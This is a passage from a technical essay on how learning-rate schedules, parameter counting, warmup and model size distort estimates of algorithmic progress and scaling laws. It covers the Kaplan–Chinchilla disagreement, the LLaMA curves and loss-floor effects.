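| New run unfinished, old run finished | Gain understated | 2× reads as 1.6× |
| New run finished, old run unfinished | Gain overstated | 2× reads as 2.4× |
| Both runs at the same fraction of their schedules | Largely cancels | 2× reads as about 2× |
| Slope taken during decay, then extended forward | Extrapolated progress too fast | Doubling compute seems to cut the loss by 0.34 nats; the formula gives 0.16 |

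The first row describes most uses of the threshold method, including the AlexNet comparisons. In the example, the new run has to reach 1.9 billion tokens before its loss, including the excess, falls to 3.26.

The same error arises when training stops early. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) studies a 600-million-parameter model whose training stopped permanently at step 154,000 of 240,000, when the cosine schedule still had the learning rate at roughly a third of its peak. The paper compares this model with a larger, fully trained one and rightly treats the smaller model's results as a conservative estimate of what the training recipe could do.

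Comparing a finished new model with an intermediate checkpoint of an old one, for instance, can overstate algorithmic progress. If the old run used a cosine schedule, a checkpoint from the middle of it makes the old recipe look worse than it was. Developers sometimes release such checkpoints, which are tempting to use because they seem to provide a baseline at any token count.

When both runs are equally far through similar schedules, their excess losses are about the same and cancel when the losses are compared. *ZEMA* (2026) relies on this to compare a new optimizer with AdamW, the standard one. Both runs followed a cosine schedule planned for 3.2 billion tokens. The paper warns that its losses at 0.4 billion tokens do not match what a run planned for 0.4 billion would reach, but considers the comparison unaffected.

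That is reasonable for most changes to a recipe. But if a new optimizer makes less noisy updates, learning-rate decay has less excess loss to remove, so part of the optimizer's lead halfway through may vanish once the learning rate has decayed in both runs. The threshold method also can't compare two runs with equally long schedules at the same fraction of the schedule, because it uses an earlier point on the new curve.

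The last row involves only one run. Suppose the 124-million-parameter model keeps a constant rate until the final fifth of its training, and the decay then removes 0.05 nats of excess loss. The formula gives a further fall of 0.06 nats from the training done in that fifth, for a total of 0.11. The measured slope is therefore 0.49 per unit of log compute, but the true slope for that stretch is about 0.27. Extending the curve at the measured slope would predict more than twice the improvement that the next doubling of compute would bring. Hägele and colleagues warn against extending a cosine curve past its end for the same reason: the improvement came from lowering the rate, which is then too low for much further progress.

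A slope that is too steep has the opposite effect when the analyst converts a lead into a compute factor, because the conversion divides the lead by the slope. The lead of 0.10 nats converts to 1.48× with the slope of 0.257 but only 1.23× with the slope of 0.49. The same measurement error can therefore make future progress look too fast and past progress look too slow.

Some developers now choose schedules partly to avoid these problems. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Japanese and English models, reports that one reason for dropping the cosine schedule in long runs is that the learning rate has only partially decayed at intermediate checkpoints.

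### The LLaMA curves

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known curves of this kind. It plots loss against training tokens for the four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA models. The smallest had 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.0 trillion tokens, while the largest had 65.2 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion. Each model followed its own cosine schedule, which lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.

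The finished small run used 6 × 6.7 billion × 1.0 trillion, or about 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP, and the large run used 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The large run therefore matched the small run's total compute after about 103 billion tokens, only 7% of the way through its schedule. With 2,000 steps of warmup and about 4 million tokens per step, the large model's learning rate was still at 99% of its peak at that point, while the small model's had fallen to 10% of its peak by the end of its run. Comparing the two curves at equal compute thus compares a model whose learning rate has fully decayed with one whose rate has barely started to decay.

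The 2023 essay *Chinchilla's Death* made this comparison for all four sizes, using Meta's published training times to redraw the curves against GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The redrawn curves seemed to contradict the view that a small model runs out of capacity and falls behind for good. Each small model learned quickly at first, then slowed down and lost its lead to the next size up, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. But later its loss fell steeply in a nearly straight line, and the 65-billion-parameter model never overtook the 33-billion one before the smaller model finished training. In Meta's later LLaMA 2 curves, the essay found smaller models retaking the lead from larger ones. It concluded that larger models yield worse results for the same compute, and that a developer might do better to train a 7-billion-parameter model for seven passes over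 trillions of tokens.

The schedule undermines each step of this argument. The following table gives the position of the 65-billion-parameter model at the moment when each smaller one finished, using the GPU-hours in the essay:

| Smaller model | GPU-hours when it finished | 65B model's progress | 65B model's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 82,432 | 8% | 99% of peak |
| 13B | 135,168 | 13% | 96% of peak |
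| 33B | 530,432 | 52% | 53% of peak |

The first row has 8% where the FLOP count gives 7% because the larger model used its chips slightly more efficiently. In every row, the smaller model's learning rate had reached 10% of its peak. The 65-billion-parameter model's failure to overtake the 33-billion one is weak evidence about capacity, because the larger model's learning rate still had about half of its decay left.

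The schedule is also a simpler explanation for the steep, straight decline. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate fastest in the middle of a run, almost in a straight line, and levels off at the end. If the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate, the schedule adds a steady decline through the middle of the curve and a flattening at the end. The essay attributes the flattening to the schedule but treats the decline as the model's true pace of learning.

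This matters most for the essay's extrapolation. The essay extends the line for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model from 184,320 GPU-hours to the 1,720,320 used for the largest model, and suggests that the small model could have reached a lower loss. The extended run would be 9.3 times as long as the real one and would use about 19 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. To train for that long, Meta would have had to stretch the cosine schedule by the same factor. The learning rate would then have fallen at about a ninth of the speed, and the part of the decline in loss that came from the schedule would have been correspondingly shallower.

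Near its end, the essay suggests that a longer schedule may be why the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model was worse at 1 trillion tokens than its LLaMA 1 counterpart. LLaMA 2 was then halfway through its run, with the learning rate at about 55% of its peak, while LLaMA 1 had finished. LLaMA 2 also processed longer passages of text at a time, so the schedule may not account for the whole difference. The essay cites the schedule tests by Hoffmann and colleagues in support, but never applies the same reasoning to its comparison of different model sizes.

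The loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much this omission could matter. It predicts a loss of 2.087 for the finished run of the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 2.096 for a 65-billion-parameter run planned to end at the same compute. This difference is within the uncertainty in the constants. If the unfinished schedule added 0.05 nats to the larger model's loss, the plot would show the smaller model ahead by about 0.06 nats. The slope method would convert that gap into a 2.3× compute advantage, while the gap predicted by the formula corresponds to only about 1.1×.

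The formula cannot settle the essay's larger claim, because it assumes the capacity limit that the essay disputes. With the formula's constants, a 6.7-billion-parameter model never reaches a loss below about 2.00, however much text it is trained on, while a 70-billion-parameter model reaches 1.96 after a completed run on 2 trillion tokens. A direct test would train the small model on a schedule planned for 19 trillion tokens and compare its final loss with the large model's.

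## Did the learning-rate schedule cause the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with a rule that called for much smaller models, and attributed the earlier result partly to losses measured before the learning-rate schedule had finished. This is the best-studied case of the schedule bias. Later experiments found that learning-rate decay lowers the loss substantially but explains little of the disagreement. The length of the warmup mattered more, as did how Kaplan's group counted parameters and configured the optimizer.

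### Two rules for sizing a model

Both rules say that the best model size grows as a power of compute:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1−a).

If a is 0.5, parameters and tokens should each grow by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated a at 0.73 after training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. At that value, ten times the compute should go to 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. (Hoffmann and colleagues restate this as 5.5 and 1.8.) This rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter.

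Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They also compared the two rules at 10^21 FLOP, where the Kaplan rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla rule gives about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. By the loss formula, the difference should be only about 0.009 nats, equivalent to 11% of the compute, because the loss changes slowly near the best size. But each further thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio between the two recommended sizes by about 5.

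### The argument about unfinished schedules

Kaplan and colleagues used nearly the same learning-rate schedule for every model, with 3,000 steps of warmup followed by a cosine decay to zero at step 250,000, or about 131 billion tokens. They fitted their formula for training curves to every step after warmup, so the fit included many losses measured before most of the decay had happened.

Kaplan and colleagues tested many schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant", provided that the learning rates summed to a large enough total and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay to almost zero. That conclusion covers finished runs, and its precision is limited because losses varied by about 0.05 nats between repeats of the same run. They also noticed that decaying all the way to zero tended to give a fixed improvement near the end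 of training.

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that measuring loss partway through a learning-rate schedule planned for 130 billion tokens makes short training look less effective than it is, and that this error contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They also cited the size of the earlier models, many of which had fewer than 100 million parameters. The compute-optimal frontier curves slightly, so a trend fitted to small models differs from one fitted to large models.

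In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann et al. tested the effect of a mismatched schedule by training models with cosine schedules 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the training run. They repeated the test for a second run length. The loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

Their main experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained each model size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times as long as the shortest. They then picked the lowest loss across all runs for each amount of compute. This loss always came from the last 15% of a run.

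These results show that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) points out that they don't show that the mismatch changes the best model size.

### Correcting one factor at a time

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 setup with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected its suspected faults in turn. Across more than 900 training runs on two datasets, they measured how the exponent a changed. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

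| Setup | Exponent a | Growth in parameters per 10× compute | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan setup reproduced | 0.835 | 6.8× | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 5.1× | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 4.0× | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 3.7× | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 3.1× | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in Porian and colleagues' smallest model the last layer holds 94% of the parameters they count. Leaving it out makes that model look nearly 16 times smaller. The omission therefore makes model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it does.

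The fixed warmup also distorted the small runs. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, or roughly 300 tokens per parameter for a 5-million-parameter model. At low budgets, small models had to train on more tokens than would otherwise be best to get past the warmup. Above those budgets, the best number of tokens grew slowly and most of the extra compute went into parameters. Porian and colleagues corrected this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

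To test the effect of decay, they gave each run its own cosine schedule, ending at 1% of the peak learning rate. In the original setup, the schedule was planned for 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used at most 10 billion, by which point the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Although the runs went from almost no decay to nearly complete decay, the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571, and from 0.603 to 0.574 on the second dataset.

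For the final test they removed decay again, keeping the learning rate constant after warmup, and tuned the learning rate, the batch size and one AdamW optimizer setting for each model size. The batch size mattered because, at the original half a million tokens per step, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The exponent was 0.497, and the fitted rule predicted a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size at Chinchilla's compute, which shows that decay is not needed to recover the Chinchilla rule.

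The size of each step in the table may depend on the order of the corrections, and the main experiments never combine the tuned optimizer with decay. The fits also use only runs below 3 × 10^19 FLOP, about a hundredth of the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments. Still, decay would have to behave very differently at larger scales to account for most of the gap.

A learning-rate schedule includes both warmup and decay, so whether it caused the disagreement depends on whether "the schedule" means both or only decay. Correcting the warmup moved the exponent by 0.10, about three times as much as adding decay. Porian and colleagues take the original hypothesis to be about decay, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay in their own test.

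The 2020 Kaplan data gave a raw exponent of 0.88, and the published 0.73 includes a theoretical correction for the oversized batches. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but restored the long warmup and again left the last layer out of the compute count, they got 0.717. Those two faults are therefore enough to explain nearly all of the gap between the published exponents of 0.73 and 0.50.

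### Counting parameters at small scale

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion largely by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. From the model sizes in the Chinchilla study, Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters ≈ M + 47,491 × M^(1/3),

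where M is the number of non-embedding parameters. With M at 10 million, embeddings make up about half of the model. With M at 1 billion, they make up less than 5%. As M grows a thousandfold from 1 million to 1 billion, the total grows only about 180-fold.

Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla loss formula and simulated training curves for 20 models of the sizes used in the 2020 study. When they counted only non-embedding parameters and compute, the simulated exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 0.74 with the original ones. A law with a true exponent of about 0.5 can therefore look like the Kaplan rule if researchers study small models and leave out the embeddings.

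They checked this by training five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. Changing the schedule had much less effect:

| Learning rate | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Same constant rate for every size | 0.58 |
| Best constant rate for each size | 0.49 |
| Best rate, one cosine schedule per size | 0.46 |
| Best rate, six cosine schedules per size | 0.49 |

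The exponent rose slightly when each model size was trained with several cosine schedules, as in the Chinchilla study, instead of one, as in the 2020 study. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts that it would fall. The models were tiny and had a context length of only 16 tokens, so the difference of 0.03 means little by itself, but it does not support the decay hypothesis. The larger drop from 0.58 to 0.49 is consistent with Porian and colleagues' finding that tuning matters.

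The two 2024 papers explain the gap differently. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to parameter counting and small scale, while Porian and colleagues also attribute a large share to warmup and note that Pearce and Song missed this. Porian and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence on warmup because they used about a thousand times as much compute and varied the warmup directly.

### Why the loss can shift while the best size stays put

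A sizing rule depends only on comparisons between models trained with the same compute. In the first worked example, the 124-million-parameter model beat models of half and twice its size by 0.04 nats. If an unfinished schedule adds 0.05 nats to all three losses, that model is still the best choice. But a compute-equivalent gain calculated by comparing its loss with that of a finished run would be off by a factor of about 1.2.

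The penalty in the 2020 runs was probably close to uniform, because at these budgets the learning rate in the best runs was still within 1.5% of its peak. To shift the best size by a factor of 5 in this example, the penalty would have to change by about 0.2 nats with each doubling of model size.

Warmup and poor tuning could plausibly cause errors that large. Porian and colleagues found that correcting each lowered the best achievable loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at larger budgets. Learning-rate decay also lowered the loss substantially, but its benefit grew with compute.

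No single comparison here cleanly isolates the benefit of decay. A model with 108 million parameters, trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, reached a loss of 3.532 with the tuned settings and no decay, and 3.442 with a cosine decay and the untuned settings. By the slope method, the gap of 0.09 nats corresponds to about 1.35× in compute, but the two runs also differ in batch size and learning rate. Ending the decay at 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the peak learning rate gave losses within 0.004 nats of each other. Bergsma and colleagues found a much larger benefit from decaying to zero, but in a run with four times as many tokens per parameter.

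The loss formula leads to the same distinction without assuming a uniform penalty. Solving for the best model size gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

Suppose decay reduces B, the constant in the data penalty, by 10%. The best model becomes 16% larger at every compute budget, but the exponent β/(α+β), which describes how its size grows with compute, stays at 0.51. The compute needed to reach any given loss falls by a factor of 1.33. An analyst who ignored the schedule would still estimate the exponent correctly, but their estimate of the compute-equivalent gain would be off by the same factor of 1.33.

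This argument requires learning-rate decay to change B but not β, and theoretical results conflict on whether it does. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, studied a one-layer model of a language model's output stage. With the learning rate and batch size tuned for each amount of data, the loss fell as D^(−1/3) under every optimizer they tried. Schedules with a limited peak rate could lower the loss but did not change the exponent.

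By contrast, *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of learning system, finds that excess error falls strictly faster with more data under an exponentially decaying learning rate than under a constant one. There are hints of the same effect in Porian and colleagues' loss curves for language models. If so, the compute saved by decay grows with scale, and a schedule error measured on a small run understates the error on a large one. The sizing rule would still change little, since raising β from 0.366 to 0.40 raises the rule's exponent only from 0.51 to 0.53.

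### Where the sizing rule stands now

Recent work mostly treats the original disagreement as resolved. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) credits Porian and colleagues with reconciling the two laws, and keeps the exponent for model size separate from the exponent for loss. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation against the original runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the raw data from 2020 are not public and uses 238 of Porian and colleagues' runs instead.

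The Chinchilla rule may need further revision. Its loss formula adds separate penalties for size and data, so the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on the number of tokens. *Skaling* finds that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. The best ratio of tokens to parameters under *Skaling*'s formula differs from the Chinchilla formula's by a factor of about 100 at the compute budgets of today's largest models, and *Skaling*'s predictions follow the measured optimum more closely. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 came from methods that do not use the additive formula, so this criticism applies mainly to extrapolations from that formula.

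Researchers later counted the correction to the sizing rule as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much less compute a developer needs after switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule, and express the saving as a multiplier that depends on the compute budget. Developers who had followed the Kaplan rule did save compute by switching, but partly because the switch undid mistakes in how researchers had counted parameters and warmed up the learning rate for small models. There would have been no saving relative to a baseline sized correctly from the start.

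## How does a model that is too small distort the estimate?

Even a run that completes its learning-rate schedule can distort the estimate if the model is too small for the amount of text it is trained on. The loss flattens as it approaches a limit set by the model's size, so each further doubling of compute reduces it less. That flat curve would suggest that the old recipe needs a huge amount of extra compute to match even a slightly better one, but a developer could reach the same loss with far less compute by training a larger model.

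The loss formula gives a sense of how large this error can be, though the worked numbers are illustrations from a formula, not measurements.

### The slope of a run and the slope of the frontier

In the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

longer training shrinks only the last term, the data penalty. The loss of a model with N parameters therefore flattens towards E + A/N^α, and no amount of text takes it lower. For 124 million parameters, this floor is 1.817 + 0.738, or about 2.555 nats.

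The slope of the run, βB/D^β per unit of log compute, shrinks towards zero along with the data penalty. The frontier flattens much more slowly, because a developer who follows it increases parameters and tokens together. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and the two penalties add up to L − E. The data penalty is therefore a fixed share of that total, α/(α + β). An extra 1% of compute also lowers the loss equally whether it pays for parameters or for tokens, so the frontier is exactly as steep at that point as the run that touches it. Multiplying the data penalty by β gives

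slope of the frontier = (L − E) × αβ/(α + β).

With these constants, αβ/(α + β) is 0.178, and each doubling of compute removes about 12% of the loss above E.

The two slopes agree only where the run touches the frontier. The table follows the 124-million-parameter model past that point and converts a lead of 0.05 nats into a compute factor on each curve:

| Tokens seen | Loss | Slope of the run | Slope of the frontier at that loss | 0.05 nats on the run | 0.05 nats on the frontier |
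|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion (2.4 per parameter) | 4.21 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.09× | 1.13× |
| 3.1 billion (25 per parameter) | 3.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.22× | 1.22× |
| 10 billion (81 per parameter) | 3.01 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.37× | 1.27× |
| 100 billion (806 per parameter) | 2.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 2.2× | 1.36× |

(The last two columns follow each curve exactly. In the bottom row, the shortcut exp(ΔL/s) would give 2.0× on the run.)

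After 100 billion tokens, the model reaches a loss of 2.75 and would need another 122 billion tokens to lower it by 0.05 nats. According to the formula, a model with about 430 million parameters reaches the same loss after only 10 billion tokens, with 35% of the compute. A developer on the frontier can then lower the loss by another 0.05 nats with 36% more compute. The error is reversed in the top row, where the model is too large for the little text it has seen. Its curve is steeper than the frontier, so a lead looks smaller than it should.

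Training at 800 tokens per parameter has precedents. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), said that OpenAI trained all its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, which is about 860 tokens per parameter for the 350-million-parameter version.

The reading on the run is also much more sensitive to the scaling-law constants than the frontier reading is, because it depends on the small data penalty that remains at the end of a long run. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with unusually high losses and very few tokens for their model size. Their alternative fit, which includes those runs, changes the bottom row to 2.8× on the run and 1.35× on the frontier. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give 1.9× and 1.38×.

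### Better use of data and better use of parameters

A lead of 0.05 nats has two possible readings, and which one is closer to the true gain depends on what the new recipe improves.

Suppose the new recipe makes each token g times as effective, so that D tokens are as useful as gD tokens were under the old one. The new run then reaches every loss with 1/g of the tokens at any model size, and the gain on the frontier is also g. A small model therefore gives the right estimate for this kind of gain, so the table's 2.2× would be correct and the frontier's 1.36× would be too low.

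Now suppose that the recipe makes each parameter h times as effective. A developer could shrink the model by a factor of h and reach the same loss on the same text, so the true gain is h at every scale. But a comparison at fixed size keeps all N parameters and converts their extra effectiveness into tokens saved. If the old run used D tokens, the threshold method gives

gain = [1 + (A/N^α)(1 − h^−α)/(B/D^β)]^(1/β).

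The numerator of the fraction is how many nats the better parameters take off the loss. The denominator is the data penalty remaining when the old run ended. If the old run was long, that penalty is small, so the new run can match the old result with a far larger data penalty and therefore stop far earlier.

An analyst can also work in the opposite direction and ask how far the old run would have to continue to match the new one's final loss. Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, notes that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how far the two answers differ. The formula gives the following values for a parameter gain of h = 1.5, with 124 million parameters and equally long runs:

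| Tokens in each run | New run reaches the old final loss | Old run reaches the new final loss | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 3.1 billion | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 10 billion | 1.7× | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| 100 billion | 3.0× | 6.4× | 1.5× |

The threshold method gives a slightly low estimate even at 3.1 billion tokens, where the old model is compute-optimal. The new recipe has more effective parameters, so a model with 124 million parameters is slightly larger than it needs when it matches the old loss.

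Using a fixed model size can also make a constant gain appear to grow with scale. In the table, the new recipe's measured advantage rises from 1.2× to 3.0× as the two curves are compared at lower losses, although its true gain never changes. Gundlach and colleagues measured a widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers, which is better evidence of real growth because they compared the best points from several model sizes.

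A single pair of final losses cannot separate the two kinds of gain. If both runs last 100 billion tokens and the new one ends 0.05 nats lower, the true gain is 2.2× if the recipe uses data better and 1.2× if it uses parameters better. The frontier's 1.36× lies between them, closer to the parameter gain. Many real changes probably do some of both. An optimizer that needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss is closer to a data gain, and SourcePulse's *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan* reports that the Muon optimizer has about 1.5 times the sample efficiency of the older Adam. Experiments are needed to determine whether that advantage holds equally at every model size.

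### GPT-2 at two sizes

Replications of GPT-2 offer a rough real-world comparison. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens for the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and assumes the same for the smallest, with 124 million. Karpathy later matched the large model's score on the HellaSwag test of everyday reasoning with under 30 billion tokens, and the small model's with under 10 billion. By this measure, newer data and training practices reduced the tokens needed by a factor of 3 to 4 for the large model and about 10 for the small one.

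The formula's data gain would give the same factor at both sizes. A parameter gain of 3.5× would give 10× for the small model, which was trained on 800 tokens per parameter, and 3.3× for the large one, which was trained on 67. The match is surprisingly good and suggests that much of the small model's tenfold gain came from its size. Gundlach notes that OpenAI trained the smallest GPT-2 further from the compute-optimal ratio.

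This evidence is still weak, because the token counts are partly guesswork, OpenAI probably repeated its training text about ten times, and Gundlach warns that the newer dataset may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely. But the choice of model affects his results. To allow for data gains in the speedrun, he used the small model's factor of 10, which brought the annual rate to 2.2×. The large model's factor would give 1.9× a year.

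### Targets that the old model cannot reach

A small model's loss floor can make the estimated gain infinite. Suppose a new recipe makes parameters 2.5 times as effective, and training a 124-million-parameter model with it on 100 billion tokens gives a final loss of 2.551. That is just under the old recipe's floor of 2.555, so the old run would never reach it, however long it continued. The threshold method instead uses the point where the new run passes the old run's final loss, and gives an estimate of 6.8×, although the true gain is 2.5×.

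Well before the floor, the estimate becomes very sensitive to the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, demonstrated this sensitivity with about a hundred published image-recognition models tested on ImageNet. They estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy had fallen, where accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first guess is right. The last column converts their halving times into annual rates:

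| Target accuracy | Halving time | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | About 250,000× |

The halving times differ by more than a factor of ten, but nearly all of the difference comes from the last step, from 84% to 88%. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match the best recent ones. Early models can reach an easier target with a moderate increase in compute, and better algorithms seem to matter less there.

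Their statistical model has a ceiling of exactly this kind, although it comes from the amount of data and not from the number of parameters. It describes accuracy as

accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data),

where both inputs are on a logarithmic scale and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With the fitted values for 2012 and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the data factor is about 0.86. Unlimited compute could therefore bring a 2012 recipe on those images to 86% accuracy but never to 88%. A target of 84% is close enough to the ceiling to be very expensive, and one of 80% is not. The same thing happens whenever an analyst holds one input fixed, whether it is data or model size, and asks how much of another would make up for it.

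These results come from a fitted model, and Epoch AI cautions in its summary of the work that its plots of compute requirements could extrapolate the model beyond its valid range. The table also conflicts with one of Erdil and Besiroglu's explanations. They find an overall halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25, and suggest that Hernandez and Brown got 16 months partly because AlexNet's accuracy was such an easy target. But AlexNet scored about 63% on this measure, and the table gives a halving time of under eight months at that level, so the choice of target can hardly explain why Hernandez and Brown's figure is twice as long.

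Fitting a formula to all the models, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for their overall estimate, avoids picking a single target capability level. Ho describes this as effectively averaging over targets, but notes that it requires a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Analysts who instead choose one level and track the model that reaches it with the least compute can get extreme results. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI mentions estimates of 30,000× and even 5^12× (244 million×) a year, which it attributes to the small number of data points behind each line. A target near the limit of what older models could do would also give extreme results.

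The highest benchmark score a small model can reach also depends on the subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that models of a given size attain in practice. For 13 billion parameters, the recent estimate is about 94% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. With model size fixed at 13 billion parameters and a target score of 60%, the estimated gain could be modest in mathematics and unbounded on MMLU-Pro. These limits reflect current practice, and better training may raise them.

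### Do small models flatten as the formula predicts?

A real small model's loss can rise during training, whereas in the formula it only falls, ever more slowly. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens sampled from the training data. Pythia is a family of models of different sizes with many public checkpoints, all trained on 300 billion tokens. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss reached a minimum and then rose late in training.

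Godey and colleagues measured how far these models fell short by fitting the size penalty to models with at least 410 million parameters and extrapolating to smaller ones. The small models' final checkpoints had losses about 8% higher than predicted. At a loss of 3, that is 0.24 nats, more than the data penalty in the worked example at 100 billion tokens. Their best checkpoints were still about 4% worse than predicted, although some of that gap is expected because the learning rate had not finished decaying at that point. The exact percentages are uncertain because the fit reused Hoffmann and colleagues' inaccurate constants for the data penalty.

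The decline also appeared on benchmarks. Between its best and final checkpoints, the 160-million-parameter model dropped from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ and from 46.5% to 43.2% on ARC-Easy, both sets of science questions. If the threshold method uses the old model's final loss as the target, and that loss is worse than the model's best, a new model reaches the target too easily and the gain looks larger than it is. Extending the old run does not help, since it may never return to its best loss.

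Godey and colleagues trace the problem to the model's last layer, which computes token probabilities from an internal list of numbers. If the list is too short, the layer cannot represent all the probability patterns needed to predict real text, a limitation known as the softmax bottleneck. To test this, they took larger trained models, replaced the last layer with new ones limited to a set number of independent dimensions, and trained only those. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 dimensions, whatever the size of the model. In the small Pythia models, the structure of the last layer also changed abruptly around the time the loss began to rise.

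The experiment with restricted layers shows that a narrow last layer hurts performance, but the evidence that it causes the late rise in loss is a correlation in a single family of models. Godey and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that all small models degrade. OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, lacked the warning sign they had found in the last layer of the small Pythia models. The smallest GPT-2 had it, but they could not tell whether its performance had suffered.

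Other plateaus have more than one possible cause. *Gaperon* (2025) reports an early plateau in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, part of a family of French and English models. At 700 billion tokens, its developers cut the learning rate to a third of its previous value, and the scores improved for another 800 billion tokens before flattening again. An analyst who saw only the first plateau could have mistaken an effect of the schedule for the limit of the model's size.

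The developers then changed the mix of training text, which brought an immediate improvement, but the last 1.5 trillion tokens added very little. *Gaperon* suggests that the model may have reached its capacity, or that the later data and learning rates were not good enough. The second plateau is unsurprising even without a hard limit, because the formula predicts that going from 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a model this size by only 0.016 nats.

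More controlled experiments also find some extra flattening. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), researchers built 1-billion-parameter models by stacking layers from a trained model half that size, then trained them further on up to 200 tokens per parameter. At the longest training lengths, the losses curved slightly above the fitted power law. The researchers captured this by replacing the token count D with an effective count D̂, given by

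1/D̂ = 1/D + 1/D_max.

However long training lasts, D̂ never exceeds D_max. Putting D̂ into the loss formula makes the run's slope about a third shallower than before by the time D equals D_max. Models that start from a smaller trained model may behave differently from models trained from scratch, so the result does not carry over directly.

The additive form of the loss formula may be part of the problem. In *Skaling*'s tests on one large collection of runs, the additive formula's errors were more than twice as large as those of *Skaling*'s own formula when both predicted longer training than they were fitted to. If extra text and extra parameters reinforce each other, as *Skaling* finds, additional text helps a small model less than a large one, and the small model's curve probably flattens sooner than the additive formula predicts. The worked figure of 2.2× at 100 billion tokens may then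 be lower than what an analyst would read off a run.

Benchmark scores can stop improving before the loss does. Qi and colleagues found that the performance of their models with up to 4 billion parameters saturated at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that much longer training sometimes made later fine-tuning less effective. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss formula still predicts a drop of 0.037 nats between 160 and 320 tokens per parameter. A gain measured in benchmark scores can therefore become inflated while the loss is still falling.

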